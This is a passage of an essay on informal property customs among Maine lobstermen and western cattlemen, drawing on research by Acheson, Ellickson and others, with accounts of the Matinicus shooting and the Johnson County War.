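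In a third treatment, the researchers brought in 12 people at a time and, after 13 rounds, sorted the six pairs into two groups without telling them. The three pairs with the fewest strikes on circles that already had a line on them became a "civil" group, and the other three became a "rude" one. Both groups hunted right whales for another 13 rounds and then, without warning, sperm whales for 13 more.

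By the end of the right-whale rounds, the civil groups made about 1.6 wasteful strikes a round, and the rude groups about 4.9. Five of the six civil groups mostly followed the fast-fish rule. When the prey changed, order in the civil groups began to break down, with a clear break in three of the six, as one would expect if the old rule no longer suited the new whale. But the civil groups did not replace it, and their use of the first-iron rule stayed flat, while in the rude groups it declined. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the civil groups may have been on the way to a new rule, which seems generous, since the data show only that the old rule was failing.

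In one civil group, a player demanded half of a circle she had dyed and then lost. The player who caught it replied that she had lost it, and gave her nothing. Each was following one of the whalers' customs, and neither understood the other's complaint.

The students played thirteen rounds in about half an hour, while whalers had generations to develop their rules. The students also could not leave, exclude anyone or damage anyone's reputation beyond the session. They could punish cheats only by striking their circles, which wasted more money. The experiment therefore cannot show that whalers failed to fit their rules to their prey, but it does show that a change of prey is not enough to produce a new rule quickly, even among cooperative people who can talk.

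### How much of Ellickson's account survives

Deal's criticism barely weakens Ellickson's larger point. Deal agrees that whalers were a close-knit community who settled disputes over very valuable property with little violence and few lawsuits, and he calls this a remarkable achievement. The captains he describes, guided by a general idea of decent behaviour, are more like the Shasta County ranchers than the captains Ellickson describes.

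The claim that whalers worked out a distinct, efficient rule for each kind of hunt is much weaker. Ellickson himself said that explanations made after the fact risk being "too pat", and that he could more confidently predict which rules whalers would never adopt than which they would. He says, for example, that no whalers used a "reasonable prospect" rule because it invited too much argument. But one of Deal's sources, the Scottish jurist Viscount Stair, described a very similar Greenland custom in 1681, under which a whale belonged to the crew that was alone in pursuing it and would probably have caught it, even if another ship took it first. Stair was writing a legal treatise, so he may have made the custom tidier than it was, as Deal says later judges did.

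## Maine lobstermen: fishing territories defended without legal title

Unlike whalers, who claimed individual animals, lobstermen on the coast of Maine claim areas of sea bottom, and each group tries to keep other people's traps out of its own area. State law does not recognise these claims. A lobsterman who defends his territory by cutting a stranger's traps is breaking the law, while the stranger usually isn't. In Shasta County, by contrast, a rancher who fetched his steer on open range was only doing more than the law required.

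Much of what outsiders know about these territories comes from James Acheson, an anthropologist at the University of Maine. He began publishing on them in the early 1970s and gave his fullest account in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988).

### Getting into a gang

A typical lobsterman works alone or with one helper from a boat about 35 feet long. The traps lie on the bottom, baited with fish scraps, and a line connects them to a floating buoy. Each owner paints the buoys in a combination of colours registered with the state. In 1997 the average lobsterman had 535 traps, which were unattended most of the time. Anyone passing can see whose traps they are and cut a line with a knife, and the owner will then probably never find the trap.

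To start fishing, a person needs a state licence and acceptance from the people who fish from the same harbour, a group Acheson called a "harbor gang". Acheson, Stockwell and Wilson (2000) explain in *Evolution of the Maine Lobster Co-management Law* that members can ordinarily fish only in their own gang's territory. Brewer (2012) writes in *Revisiting Maine's lobster commons* that lobstermen keep newcomers out unless they have strong local ties, usually through family.

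The islands are stricter and have something closer to membership rules. In *How territoriality can protect Maine's lobsters* (Low 2003), Criehaven lobsterman Charlie Stone says that a newcomer there has to buy out an existing fisherman's share and be accepted by the others. Being the child of a Criehaven lobsterman helps. Stone's daughter Kristi was fishing 150 traps there on a student licence and would qualify for a full one after 1,000 hours, but she would still have to wait for somebody on the island to retire. On Matinicus, 20 miles out to sea from Rockland, anyone who fishes there must live there. Acheson traced this practice back at least to the 1890s in a 2009 Soundings article, *Maine shooting has roots in a generations-old conflict between lobstering statutes*.

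Nothing on the water marks where one territory ends and the next begins. Cardoso (2020), who worked a season as crew on a Bar Harbor boat while researching *The lobster gangs of Maine in a changing fishery*, reports that lobstermen close to land find the line by landmarks on shore. Traps are also a guide, because a gang sets them in the same places every year. Newcomers learn the rest by trial and error. Theodore Hoskins, a minister to the island fisheries, told Soundings that lobstermen are always "pushing the edges" of where they can fish, and that a neighbour will let them know when they have gone too far. A boundary is therefore roughly what the neighbours will currently tolerate, so it is harder to look up than the closed range in Shasta County, which is mapped.

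### Two kinds of territory

Acheson distinguished two kinds of territory. In a nucleated territory, a gang has firm control near its harbour and less control farther out, where boats from several harbours mix. In a perimeter-defended territory, the gang defends the whole boundary. Most mainland territories seem to have been nucleated. According to Cardoso's summary of the 1988 book, control weakened at about three nautical miles, and gangs tolerated a good deal of mixing beyond that, probably because few boats went that far in winter. Island territories are closer to the perimeter-defended kind.

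Acheson concluded that the difference affected how hard lobstermen fished, and so affected both the lobsters and the economics of catching them. Suppose, for example, that ten boats share a ground that yields 100,000 pounds of lobster a year however many traps are on it. If each boat sets 500 traps, each lands 10,000 pounds. If one boat doubles its traps, it has 1,000 of the 5,500 and lands about 18,200 pounds, while the others drop to about 9,100. The others will probably double their traps too, and then each boat lands 10,000 pounds again but has paid for 500 extra traps and the bait and fuel to tend them. The ten would do better to agree on 500 each, but the agreement does little good if boats from the next harbour can move in and take a share of the catch.

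The dozen or so lobstermen on the island of Monhegan agreed in 1974 to limit themselves to 600 traps each, or about 7,200 around the whole island. By tradition they fished only from New Year's Day to 25 June, and Low reports that if somebody was ill or had broken gear on New Year's Day, the rest waited.

Territories may also conserve lobsters, but this is less certain. Hoskins thinks they do, because people who fish the same bottom every year have reason to look after it. But lobster numbers have boomed along the whole coast, under both kinds of territory, and Brewer lists warmer water, fewer predators and trap bait as likely causes.

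### From a note on a buoy to a cut line

Hoskins told Soundings that someone who sets traps over the line first gets a warning, either a note on a buoy or a hitch of line tied around its spindle. Next, somebody cuts the trap line and reties it, which does no damage but shows what could have happened. If that fails, somebody hauls the traps and leaves their doors open so that they catch nothing, and finally cuts them loose. In extreme cases a boat may come adrift from its mooring. Cardoso describes a similar sequence that begins with verbal threats. People who live in the same villages also gossip about, slander and shun offenders, which Brewer thinks can have serious consequences where everyone does business with everyone else.

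Starting with a note makes sense because the boundary is vague and the intruder may not know he has crossed it. If the dispute reaches the last step, he can lose his traps. Soundings put the price of a trap at about $80 in 2009, so a lobsterman with 400 of them could lose $32,000.

The threat does not need to be certain. Suppose a lobsterman could earn an extra $2,000 in a season by putting 100 traps over the line, and would lose all 100, worth $8,000, if the other gang cut them. If G is the gain, L the loss and p the chance of being cut off, the intrusion pays on average when

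(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L).

Here that gives 2,000/10,000, so he should stay away unless he thinks the chance is below one in five. Near a harbour, where the owners of the ground pass every day, the chance is presumably much higher than that. Ten miles out in winter it might not be, which fits the way that control fades with distance. (The $2,000 is invented. Real lobstermen also care about being right.)

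Cutting is also risky for the defenders, who have hundreds of their own traps on the bottom. If both sides retaliate, they start a gear war in which everyone loses money. Cardoso reports that fear of a gear war generally stopped these conflicts from escalating. The ranchers in the repeated game at the start of the report could punish each other by withdrawing help, while lobstermen can reach each other's property all year.

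A lobsterman whose trap lines are cut has a good legal claim but, by most accounts, often keeps quiet about it, probably for several reasons. It is hard to prove who cut a line at sea without witnesses, and the marine patrol is small. (In 2009 it had 50 officers, according to Soundings, which is too few to watch the islands around the clock.) The victim will have to go on setting his traps near the same people. He may also know that his traps were in someone else's territory, in which case a complaint would lose him sympathy at home. Officials do not go looking for cases either. Acheson and colleagues describe a tacit acceptance of the territories among state officials, which lasts as long as violence and damage stay small and out of public view. When somebody does report a violation, the state prosecutes, "long-standing tradition aside", so a report can bring a criminal case against a neighbour.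 How much each reason matters is a guess, because unreported cuttings leave no record.

### How the lines move

A boundary depends on what the neighbours will defend, so it can shift when one side becomes stronger or more determined. Gangs in harbours up rivers and bays had little room and often pushed towards the open sea, and Cardoso notes that some thought the new ground worth the traps they lost. Other changes were peaceful, and Acheson recounts in *Capturing the Commons* that a mainland gang sometimes took over an island's waters after the islanders moved to the mainland.

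Acheson and Gardner (2005) modelled this history as a game in which each gang decides whether to invade and whether to defend. They identify three stages in the territorial system over the past century and explain them by changes in factors such as technology, travel costs and the ability to organise a group for attack or defence. As a rough illustration from the inequality above, if a faster boat raises the gain from intruding from $2,000 to $4,000, the intruder can accept a one-in-three chance of losing the traps instead of one in five. The defenders then have to be more vigilant to keep the same boundary.

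Waring and Acheson (2018) argue in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering* that territoriality spread through selection among gangs, meaning roughly that gangs that defended ground did better than gangs that didn't. They assembled their historical evidence after the fact, so it fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

In Frenchman Bay, beside Mount Desert Island, a customary boundary has recently broken down. Bar Harbor's lobstermen traditionally controlled most of the bay, but over about twenty years they lost a large part of it to lobstermen from harbours at its head. Cardoso's maps show boats from both groups now sharing the water. The lobstermen she interviewed blamed the student licence programme, which brought in young people whose families had never fished and who, they thought, did not respect the old boundaries.

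Cardoso's figures for the surrounding management zone only partly support the interviewees' accounts. Student licences rose from 52 in 1997 to 168 in 2018. The other licence holders bought 235,982 trap tags in 1997, an average of 365 each, and 324,870 in 2018, an average of 623, which implies about 650 of these holders in the first year and 520 in the second. Adding the students makes roughly 700 and 690, so the number of people hardly changed while the amount of gear grew. The zone is much larger than the bay, and the upper harbours may well have grown while others shrank. Cardoso's evidence also came mostly from one side, with maps from nine Bar Harbor captains and two from the upper bay. Still, crowding by traps probably deserves more of the blame than the interviewees gave it.

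### The state draws its own lines

Some gangs have asked the state for help. In 1984 lobstermen on Swans Island persuaded it to create a special conservation zone around the island. They accepted stricter rules than the rest of the coast, and in return state wardens kept other harbours' boats out. Monhegan did the same after mainland boats began fishing its waters in 1995. Both sides lost traps, and a Monhegan boat sank mysteriously in Port Clyde. The state then closed the water for two miles around the island to everyone else and turned the islanders' trap limit and season into law. (Low dates this to 1998, *Capturing the Commons* to 1995.)

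A much broader law followed in 1995. Maine's legislature had argued about trap limits since 1956 without agreeing on one, largely because 600 traps was a lot in the east of the state while some boats in Casco Bay fished more than 1,800. The law set a ceiling of 1,200 traps and allowed for zones along the coast, eventually seven, each with an elected council of lobstermen. If two-thirds of the voters in a zone approved a lower limit, the commissioner of marine resources could make it binding. By the summer of 1998, every zone had voted for a limit of 600 or 800 traps.

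Acheson and colleagues report that the number of traps rose under the limits. Brewer agrees, though she thinks it rose more slowly than it would have otherwise. For example, a harbour might have one boat fishing 1,200 traps and nine fishing 400 each, for a total of 4,800. A limit of 800 cuts the big boat's traps by a third and requires no cuts from the others. But if the others fear that the state will freeze everyone at current levels, or just want a larger share, they may build up to 800. If they all do, the harbour has 8,000 traps and the big boat's share falls from 25 per cent to 10.

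Owners of big boats resented this, and four of them sued the state and got the trap limit in one zone raised from 600 back to 800. They also lobbied successfully for a freeze on trap numbers and for limits on new licences, under which a zone might admit one newcomer for every two or three people who left. Brewer objects that such limits shut out crew and other villagers with few other job options.

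Limiting entry to each zone required firm boundaries. The officials who drew them had followed existing territorial lines and expected no serious disputes, but all seven zones soon had one. A new rule barred lobstermen from placing more than 49 per cent of their traps in another zone, which meant 392 for someone with 800. Some had always put most of their winter gear in offshore water that now belonged to the next zone. Elsewhere, disputes arose from unequal trap limits. A lobsterman who fished in two zones had to follow the stricter zone's rules, so boats from the 600-trap zone west of Pemaquid Point could cross to the east, but boats from the 800-trap zone had to give up 200 traps to go west. State officials and the councils settled two of the disputes in 2000 by creating buffer zones open to both sides.

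Many gangs had a mixed area at the edge of their territory before anybody drew a line on a chart. In *Capturing the Commons*, Acheson writes that people in these disputes "artfully constructed" traditional boundaries that gave them more good fishing bottom. He concludes that access to lobsters drove the changes and that conservation came second. Accounts of other customs call for the same caution, because people usually describe a custom to an official or a researcher when they want something from it.

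### The shooting on Matinicus

Matinicus had about 50 year-round residents in 2009, and about 25 serious resident lobstermen. Lobstermen had to live on the island to fish there, but many also had houses on the mainland, where they went in winter, so it was not obvious what counted as living on the island.

Alan Miller, a successful mainland lobsterman, thought he had a right to fish off Matinicus because his wife, Janan, had grown up on the island and the couple owned property there. Some islanders disagreed, and four years of conflict and cut gear followed, according to John Fetterman, a major in the marine patrol.

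On 20 July 2009, officers were on the island investigating a report that Chris Young, a 41-year-old lobsterman, had threatened Miller. Earlier that day Miller's father-in-law, Vance Bunker, a 68-year-old who also fished from the island, had reportedly used pepper spray on Young aboard Bunker's boat. Bunker and Young met again on the main pier as Miller was arriving in his boat with an officer aboard. Janan Miller was there with a shotgun. A bullet from a .22 handgun hit Young in the neck.

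Bunker faced a charge of elevated aggravated assault and had to stay off the island while on $125,000 bail. Young's lawyers sued him for $4 million, citing nerve damage that might keep Young from working. Both cases were still open when Soundings reported on them in October 2009. State officials ordered the waters around Matinicus closed to lobstering for two weeks in the middle of the summer harvest, but reopened them after four days when lobstermen went to court. Fetterman warned that the commissioner would close them again if the violence went on, and said that nobody out there could survive a closure. Like the threat to close the range at Oak Run, this warning gave everyone on the island a reason to restrain the few who were fighting, because a closure would have hurt them all.

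A lawsuit from the year before suggests how islanders had enforced the rule. Victor Ames, 75, a lifelong resident of Matinicus, had heart surgery in 2005 and hired a mainlander to tend 400 of his traps. Ames alleged that people in several boats surrounded the man in May 2006 and threatened to destroy his gear, and that Ames lost 380 traps the next month, worth about $30,000 at $80 each. He also claimed that somebody later fired a shotgun at him. He sued 23 islanders, including Bunker and Young, and the state's Department of Marine Resources, which he accused of colluding with them. The department denied it, and the parties had settled by August 2009. If Ames's allegations are roughly right, even a lifelong islander could lose his traps for letting an outsider haul them.

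Matinicus is not typical of the whole coast. Acheson thought it had more than its share of feuds, some of them between families and not about territory. Fetterman said this was the first dispute in his thirty years to become so violent. The rule itself seems to have failed there. Escalating warnings can teach an intruder where the line is, but Miller knew where it was and believed he was on the right side of it. Each cut trap would therefore have looked to him like an unprovoked attack, much as in the quarrels between settlers and Maori over fencing.

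### Offshore grounds and crowded wharves

Lobsters move into deeper water in winter, and since the late 1990s more boats have followed them because navigation equipment has improved and other fisheries have declined. At first, Acheson saw lobstermen who found a productive spot offshore fish it for a long time and then begin to defend it, as he thinks their predecessors had done near the coast in the nineteenth century.

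Cardoso found looser territorial claims around Mount Desert Rock, about 18 miles out. The captains who fish there have begun to feel that the ground is theirs, but they tolerate boats from other harbours. Federal permits may be part of the reason. Fishing that far out requires one, the government stopped issuing new ones in 1999, and only about a fifth of the state's lobster boats have them. A whole harbour is therefore unlikely to fish the same offshore ground, so there may be no gang to defend it. Only six captains marked offshore grounds on her maps, and the pattern could change within a few more winters.

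In April 2026, Bangor Daily News reported a dispute over access to the water. At Spruce Head, south of Rockland, a co-operative of about 40 lobstermen has a wharf next to one owned by Mazzetta, a Chicago seafood company that buys from 58 local fishermen. Mazzetta wants to extend its dock. The co-op says this would leave a lane too narrow for boats over 50 feet to reach its loading station, and would put it out of business. Mazzetta describes the work as storm repairs with room for 20 more vessels, and dropped part of the plan after the co-op complained.

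A state board approved the extension in January, and the co-op appealed in February. State inspectors then found that Mazzetta had installed two floating docks without permits. About a month later, the company tied up a disused 45-foot boat, the *Jack Black*, where the new dock would go. Some co-op members had to carry their traps, which weigh 40 to 60 pounds each, down to their boats by hand. Loading at Tenants Harbor instead, half an hour away by boat, would have cost about $1,000 in fuel.

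The co-op appealed to many officials, including the town's selectmen, the governor and the Coast Guard. State law generally requires a new dock to stand 25 feet back from the neighbour's boundary, and it forbids building anything that blocks a neighbour's way to navigable water. But it often doesn't specify who should enforce these rules, and the town has repeatedly refused to appoint a harbourmaster. One selectman expected a judge to settle the dispute.

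Jarod Bray, a co-op member who fishes around Matinicus, said that in a trap war "people can lose a little money, and everybody gets mad", but that this dispute could put a whole group of fishermen and their crews out of business. The usual warnings would not help much either, because Mazzetta buys lobsters and has no traps of its own at risk. In April the *Jack Black* was still at the wharf, and the court had not yet set a date for the appeal.

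## Western cattlemen: customary range without title

When the American Civil War ended in 1865, Texas had huge herds of cattle and few buyers. Cattlemen began driving the animals north, and within two decades herds were grazing the Great Plains as far as Montana. Like the lobstermen of Maine, the cattlemen divided up grounds they did not own. Their claims were less secure because the federal government owned most of the grass and was offering it to anyone who would settle there, whereas Maine's officials quietly tolerated the lobster territories.

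### Claiming a range

A cattleman could not legally acquire enough federal land to make a living. According to *High Noon on the Western Range* (McFerrin and Wills 2007), a cow in the dry West needed 20 to 40 acres, so a rancher with 2,000 cows needed at least 40,000 acres. The land laws let one person claim at most 1,120 acres, enough for 28 to 56 cows. Some of those acres were free to settlers, and the rest cost $1.25 each, although one estimate put the market value of such land below ten cents an acre.

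Cattlemen claimed a range by using it first and publicly announcing their claim. In April 1884 Charles Johnston announced in the *Glendive Times*, a Montana newspaper, that a valley off Glendive Creek was his stock range. Colorado College's *From the Old West to the New West and Back Again*, a 2005 essay by the economist Terry Anderson, quotes his notice and says other cattlemen posted theirs on signs.

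Ranchers strengthened these customary claims by controlling water. Legends of America's *The Cattle Kings* describes ranchers and their hired men filing legal claims along the rivers of the northern Plains, which made the dry land beyond of little use to anyone else. A free homestead of 160 acres, laid out as a strip a quarter of a mile deep, covers a mile of riverbank. If cattle graze up to three miles from water, the strip's owner controls 1,920 acres on that side of the river, twelve times the area of the homestead. Richards (1948) saw the same method when he looked for a ranch in Oklahoma in 1897, where each cattleman had filed on a stream and then fenced as much of the adjoining government land as he needed.

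Cattlemen came to regard these ranges as property. An article in *The Southwestern Historical Quarterly* (1916) describes how the first arrivals on public land thought of it as "their range" and of later ones as intruders. Buyers also paid for range rights. McFerrin and Wills cite one set in Wyoming that sold for more than $200,000, and take such prices as a sign that custom protected the rights well. But Cassity's *Roundups on Wyoming’s Open Range* (2011) describes the customary range as vague, usually unfenced and usually unenforceable. These descriptions could both be accurate, because a vague boundary would not keep out a neighbour's steer, but a buyer still gained a recognised place among the district's cattlemen, which was worth money as long as the cattlemen could keep other people out.

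### Brands, roundups and mavericks

The cattlemen's associations were mainly responsible for keeping people out. According to the historian Ernest Osgood, quoted in Anderson's essay, they aimed to secure each owner's title to his herd and its calves, protect the herd, and prevent overcrowding on public land. The most powerful, the Wyoming Stock Growers' Association, began in 1872 as a county group formed to fight rustlers and had taken its statewide name by 1879, according to its entry in the archival directory SNAC.

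With no fences, the herds mixed, and an owner could identify his animals only by their brands. One study that Cassity quotes counted about 5,000 brands in use in Wyoming. The association printed its members' brands in books small enough for a hip pocket.

Ranchers sorted their herds at joint roundups twice a year. In spring the cowboys branded each calf with its mother's mark, and in autumn they picked out the animals ready for market. The Wyoming association ran its first roundups in 1874, in two districts, and by 1884 it had 31. Newspapers published the starting date and the route, which usually followed the streams. A foreman in each district settled disputes and gave ranchers permission to take their cattle away. One participant remembered 18 outfits and more than 200 riders gathering about 6,000 cattle in a morning. They held the animals in separate bunches, and the outfits took turns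 cutting out their own.

A maverick, an unbranded animal whose owner nobody could identify, was harder to deal with. At first cattlemen divided mavericks by rules such as proportional allotment, which gave an owner with a tenth of the cattle a tenth of the mavericks. But a maverick belonged to whoever branded it, so anyone who started branding before the roundup could take more than his share. McFerrin and Wills report that the sharing agreements began to fail as the range filled up.

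Cowboys were the people most likely to brand early, and cattlemen in both Montana and Wyoming forbade their hands to own cattle. The Wyoming ranchers kept the ban, but Morriss (2005) reports in *Hayek & Cowboys* that the Montana ranchers soon dropped it because they decided that a man took better care of a herd with his own cows in it.

### The cost of being left out

In 1883 the cattlemen of the Musselshell range in Montana published a description of their range in a Helena newspaper and declared it overstocked. They warned that anyone who brought in a new herd could not use their corrals or join their roundups. FEE's *How the Western Cattlemen Created Property Rights* (2005) gives this notice as an example of how associations kept newcomers out.

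The threat was serious because a roundup costs nearly the same however many owners share it. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty owners each have 2,000 cattle scattered over a district, and that sending riders over all of it costs $20,000. If they share the roundup, each pays $1,000, or 50 cents a head. An owner who has to search the same ground alone pays $10 a head, which could easily be more than his profit. Riders for one ranch often did find its cattle spread over about 240 miles, according to *Wyoming and the Texas Ranching System*.

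Expelling one of the twenty cattlemen costs the other nineteen about $53 each. Unlike cutting a lobsterman's traps, it requires no violence and breaks no law. In the repeated game, a quarrel costs the expelled cattleman far more than it costs his neighbours.

But this worked only on people who needed a roundup. A family with a few cows beside the cabin didn't need one, and neither did a sheepman whose herder stayed with the flock.

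### The case for an orderly West

Economists have used cattlemen's associations as evidence that people can create property rights without a state. *Cattlemen's associations and property rights in land in the American West* (Dennen, 1976) is the source FEE's account uses for the Musselshell notice and for the spread of such groups from Kansas and New Mexico to the Canadian border. The associations also tried to limit their members' herds and to make each owner supply enough good bulls. Otherwise, a member who brought none would have had his cows bred at his neighbours' expense.

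Anderson and Hill (1979), in *American Experiment in Anarcho-Capitalism*, concluded that private groups had kept order in the West between 1830 and 1900. They thought the region was close enough to anarcho-capitalism, in which private firms and voluntary groups supply even policing and courts, to test whether it could work. Besides the cattlemen, they pointed to Iowa farmers who settled on federal land before they could buy it. These farmers registered one another's claims, elected judges, and pledged not to trade with anyone who seized a neighbour's claim.

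The paper, which Mises Daily republished as *The Not So Wild, Wild West*, bases its claim that the West was peaceful partly on a count of killings in five cattle towns. The towns had 45 homicides between 1870 and 1885, an average of 1.5 per cattle-trading season. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the towns were small. In a town of 1,500 people, 1.5 killings a year is a rate of 100 per 100,000, while the recent US rate is below 10. The count also leaves out the range, where the disputes over grass took place. In the survey *Western Violence*, the historian Brown (1993) writes of "almost countless episodes" of violence in the West.

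Anderson and Hill admit that formal government was "always lurking in the background", and that the cattlemen's associations often enforced their rules more violently than the Iowa farmers did. They developed the argument in a 2004 book. Alston's review, *The Not So Wild, Wild West*, describes the book as an "analytical narrative" with a clear theory behind it. Evidence of this kind can show that private order was possible in particular places, but not how often it failed elsewhere.

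### What the associations needed from the state

Even the brand depended partly on law. Anderson's essay acknowledges that cattlemen turned to territorial and state governments to register and enforce brands. FEE explains that these laws barred anyone from transferring cattle without a registered brand and required a bill of sale from anyone holding an animal with someone else's brand. In Nebraska, cattlemen formed an association in 1875 and immediately asked for help. Nebraskaland (2022) reports that the legislature responded by authorising stock inspectors and setting a legal season for roundups.

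The Wyoming association went much further. Jackson (1947), in *Railroad Relations of the Wyoming Stock Growers Association*, describes it as powerful and says it protected its members' political as well as economic interests. In 1882 stockmen held 55 per cent of the seats in the territorial legislature, and at least a third of the legislators belonged to the association. Wyoming also made farmers fence cattle out, as on open range in California.

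The Maverick Law of 1884 put the roundup under the association's legal control. Mavericks in effect became its property, and according to Wyoming History Day's *Maverick Bill*, only members could buy them at auction. The association also confiscated and sold cattle with brands it attributed to rustlers. Their owners could ask for the proceeds, but the association decided what counted as proof of ownership. The auctions paid most of the cost of its inspectors and detectives, who numbered 22 in 1885. The association also barred cowboys who ran their own cattle from the roundup.

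A cattleman who lost only his neighbours' help could still try to gather his own herd, but after 1884 he could lose the herd as well. Morriss, who studies the associations as examples of Friedrich Hayek's idea that law can grow out of custom, argues that the Wyoming cattlemen became oppressive only when they abandoned voluntary association and took over the government. He finds that cattlemen in Montana, who never gained as much political power, got on much better with outsiders.

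In Texas, cattlemen could get title to their range because the state sold them land in tracts of any size. One ranch, the XIT, covered parts of ten counties. A rancher who fenced such a tract owned every unbranded calf inside it and did not need a joint roundup. He also welcomed farmers, because he could sell them land.

### The people custom left out

Custom gave a range to whoever used it first, but the cattlemen were not the first to use the Plains. Native nations had hunted bison there until, in the two decades after the Civil War, hunters nearly exterminated the animals and the army forced the surviving tribes onto reservations. The cattlemen's private order depended on the army having already removed the tribes. Anderson and Hill set these conflicts aside and study order only among white settlers. They attribute the fighting between settlers and tribes to the lack of a starting point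 that both sides recognised. That seems too generous to the settlers, since a rule of first use applied to everyone would have favoured the tribes.

Cattlemen could negotiate with Native owners when they had to. In 1883 an association in Indian Territory leased more than six million acres from the Cherokee Nation. But the Dawes Act of 1887 divided reservations into small family plots and opened much of the remaining land to outsiders.

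Custom also protected the grass poorly. As with lobster traps, each owner gained by adding cattle while the others bore most of the harm. The associations were better at turning away new herds than at making their own members sell cattle, and by 1883 the Musselshell cattlemen were calling their range overstocked. In *Bureaucratic Opposition to the Assignment of Property Rights*, Libecap argues that common ownership encouraged overgrazing on the western range, and that the federal departments were partly responsible because they had their own reasons to oppose ranchers' private claims.

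The winter of 1886–87 bankrupted many cattlemen, and the losses ruined the Wyoming association, which was supposed to prevent overgrazing. Its membership dropped from 349 to 183 by 1889. The losses are not a measure of overgrazing, because storms also kill cattle on lightly stocked land, especially where owners leave them to fend for themselves.

Some cattlemen tried to replace the vague customary boundary with wire fences. They fenced their own land in ways that also closed off public land. A man who owned a strip around a government pasture, for instance, could fence the strip and keep the pasture to himself. Congress banned such enclosures in 1885, and in *United States v. Bradford* a court ruled that nobody could enclose public land under the pretence of enclosing his own.

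Sheep arrived in large numbers at about the same time. According to a timeline by the Wyoming State Historic Preservation Office, about 200,000 were on the Laramie Plains in 1882, and sheep entered the Powder River Basin, in the north-east, a year later. Cattlemen fought sheepmen who came onto ranges the cattlemen regarded as theirs. Morriss reports that Anderson and Hill attribute these fights to incompatible ways of organising the work, not to any natural conflict between the animals. The sheepmen had as much right to the public grass as the cattlemen.

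Homesteaders had a stronger claim than ranchers who held range by custom, because the law offered homesteaders title. They could fence off a creek that a rancher had relied on for years, and he could not stop them in court. Nor could ranchers pressure a family by excluding it from the roundup if the family never used it.

### The Johnson County War

The farmers and small stockmen of Wyoming settled most densely in the north-east, where streams made irrigation cheap. The large cattlemen regarded Johnson County, in that region, as a refuge for rustlers. The county's court convicted defendants in five of nine cattle-theft cases in 1885. In 1889 it tried fourteen cases and convicted nobody, and no theft cases appear in its records after that.

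The association was losing its other powers too. It could no longer pay for its detective bureau and closed it in 1888. In 1891 the legislature repealed the Maverick Law and gave control of the roundup to a public board. In 1892 farmers and small stockmen formed a rival association in northern Wyoming and announced their own roundup a month before the legal one, which would let them brand the mavericks and sort the herds first.

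Several leading members of the old association then recruited gunmen from around the West. They later said they had only meant to clear out rustlers. McFerrin and Wills argue that the members also planned to take over the courthouse and thereby the county's legal process. On 6 April 1892 the force set out on the 120-mile march to Buffalo, accompanied by reporters. About 50 miles short of the town, the men heard that alleged rustlers were at a nearby ranch and decided to go after them first. The siege lasted all day and killed two of the alleged rustlers, and word of it reached Buffalo in the meantime.

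The sheriff, Red Angus, raised more than 200 men. The invaders retreated to the TA Ranch, where his posse surrounded them on 11 April. Wyoming's governor appealed to the president, Benjamin Harrison, and cavalry arrived two days later and arrested the invaders, which in effect rescued them. Legends of America's *Johnson County War, Wyoming* reports that the hired Texans vanished once they were out on bail, that material witnesses disappeared, and that the court dismissed the case because of the cost. Local people ransacked many of the organisers' ranches. The Republicans, the cattlemen's party, lost every county but one in that autumn's elections.

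### Was the war predictable?

McFerrin and Wills treat the war as a contest between two rational opponents over land worth L. By spending money or taking risks, a rancher can raise P, his chance of driving the homesteader off. If he fails, he loses the land only if the federal government backs the homesteader, which happens with probability F. The homesteader's efforts to hold on raise F. Rearranged, their equations become:

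Rancher's expected gain = L − (1 − P)FL − cost of his effort

Homesteader's expected gain = (1 − P)FL − cost of his effort

Suppose that L is $1,000, P is 0.6 and F is 0.5. The homesteader then has a 20 per cent chance of getting the land. If the rancher can raise P to 0.7, that chance falls to 15 per cent, so the effort is worth up to $50 to him. If stronger federal support has raised F to 0.8, the same effort is worth $80. Washington's support for homesteaders therefore gives the rancher more reason to fight. In the same way, raising F from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth $40 to the homesteader when P is 0.6, but $70 if the rancher has lost the local courts and P has dropped to 0.3. McFerrin and Wills expect violence to become more likely when both sides have reason to try harder, and they argue that six changes gave them that reason:

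| Factor | Change before 1892 |
|---|---|
| Value of land | Crop prices up 38% and freight costs down 37% from 1884 to 1891 |
| Cost of holding a claim | Real price of barbed wire down 64% from 1880 to 1890 |
| Strength of the association | Inspectors and detectives down from 22 in 1885 to 8 in 1892 |
| Federal support for homesteaders | Ban on enclosing public land in 1885, and a more sympathetic land office |
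| Local support for ranchers | No convictions for cattle theft in 1889, and the Maverick Law repealed |
| Ranchers relative to farmers | Close to even in the north-east, so each side might expect to win |

The sixth factor has to explain why the war broke out in Johnson County, since most of the others applied across Wyoming or the whole West. The census did not count ranchers and farmers by county, so McFerrin and Wills estimated the ratio of cattlemen to farmers from the share of farmland under grain. Their formula gives 1.09 in Johnson County, 1.34 in the whole state, and 1.05 in Fremont County, which had no war. The census figure for the state was 1.61, so the formula's error there (0.27) was larger than the difference it found between Johnson County and the state (0.25).

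Several of the predictions also depend on assuming that homesteaders respond more strongly than ranchers to any change. Federal troops saved the ranchers in 1892, whatever Washington's sympathies had been in 1885. The order of events is better evidence than the model. The cattlemen sent for gunmen after they had lost the detectives, the courts, the statute and finally the roundup.

McFerrin and Wills, like Morriss, blame federal land law for ignoring ranchers' claims while recognising those of miners and squatting farmers. That law made conflict likely, but it can't fully explain Wyoming's Johnson County War, because Montana's cattlemen lived under it too.

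### From the roundup to the permit

Barbed wire did more than any battle to end the customary range. Producers found a cheap way to make it in 1874, and its price fell by about 64 percent after inflation between 1880 and 1890. Homesteaders could now afford to fence cattle out of their crops, which mattered in states that awarded damages only to farmers with a lawful fence. (Huang found that in much of the Plains, the fence law itself also changed how much people farmed.) A rancher with wire could keep his herd at home, feed it through the winter and control its breeding. Once herds stayed behind fences, ranchers had less need of a joint roundup, so the threat of being excluded from it lost its force.

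Homesteaders kept breaking up the range, but much of the driest land attracted nobody. Ranchers went on grazing this public land without title, and in 1934 the Taylor Grazing Act put it under federal regulation. The act created grazing districts and required permits, according to WyoHistory's *Wyoming Stock Growers Association*. According to Anderson's essay, committees of local ranchers ran the districts at first. Ranchers were again deciding among themselves who could use the public grass, now backed by federal permits.

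## Robots.txt: a voluntary boundary on the web meets AI crawlers

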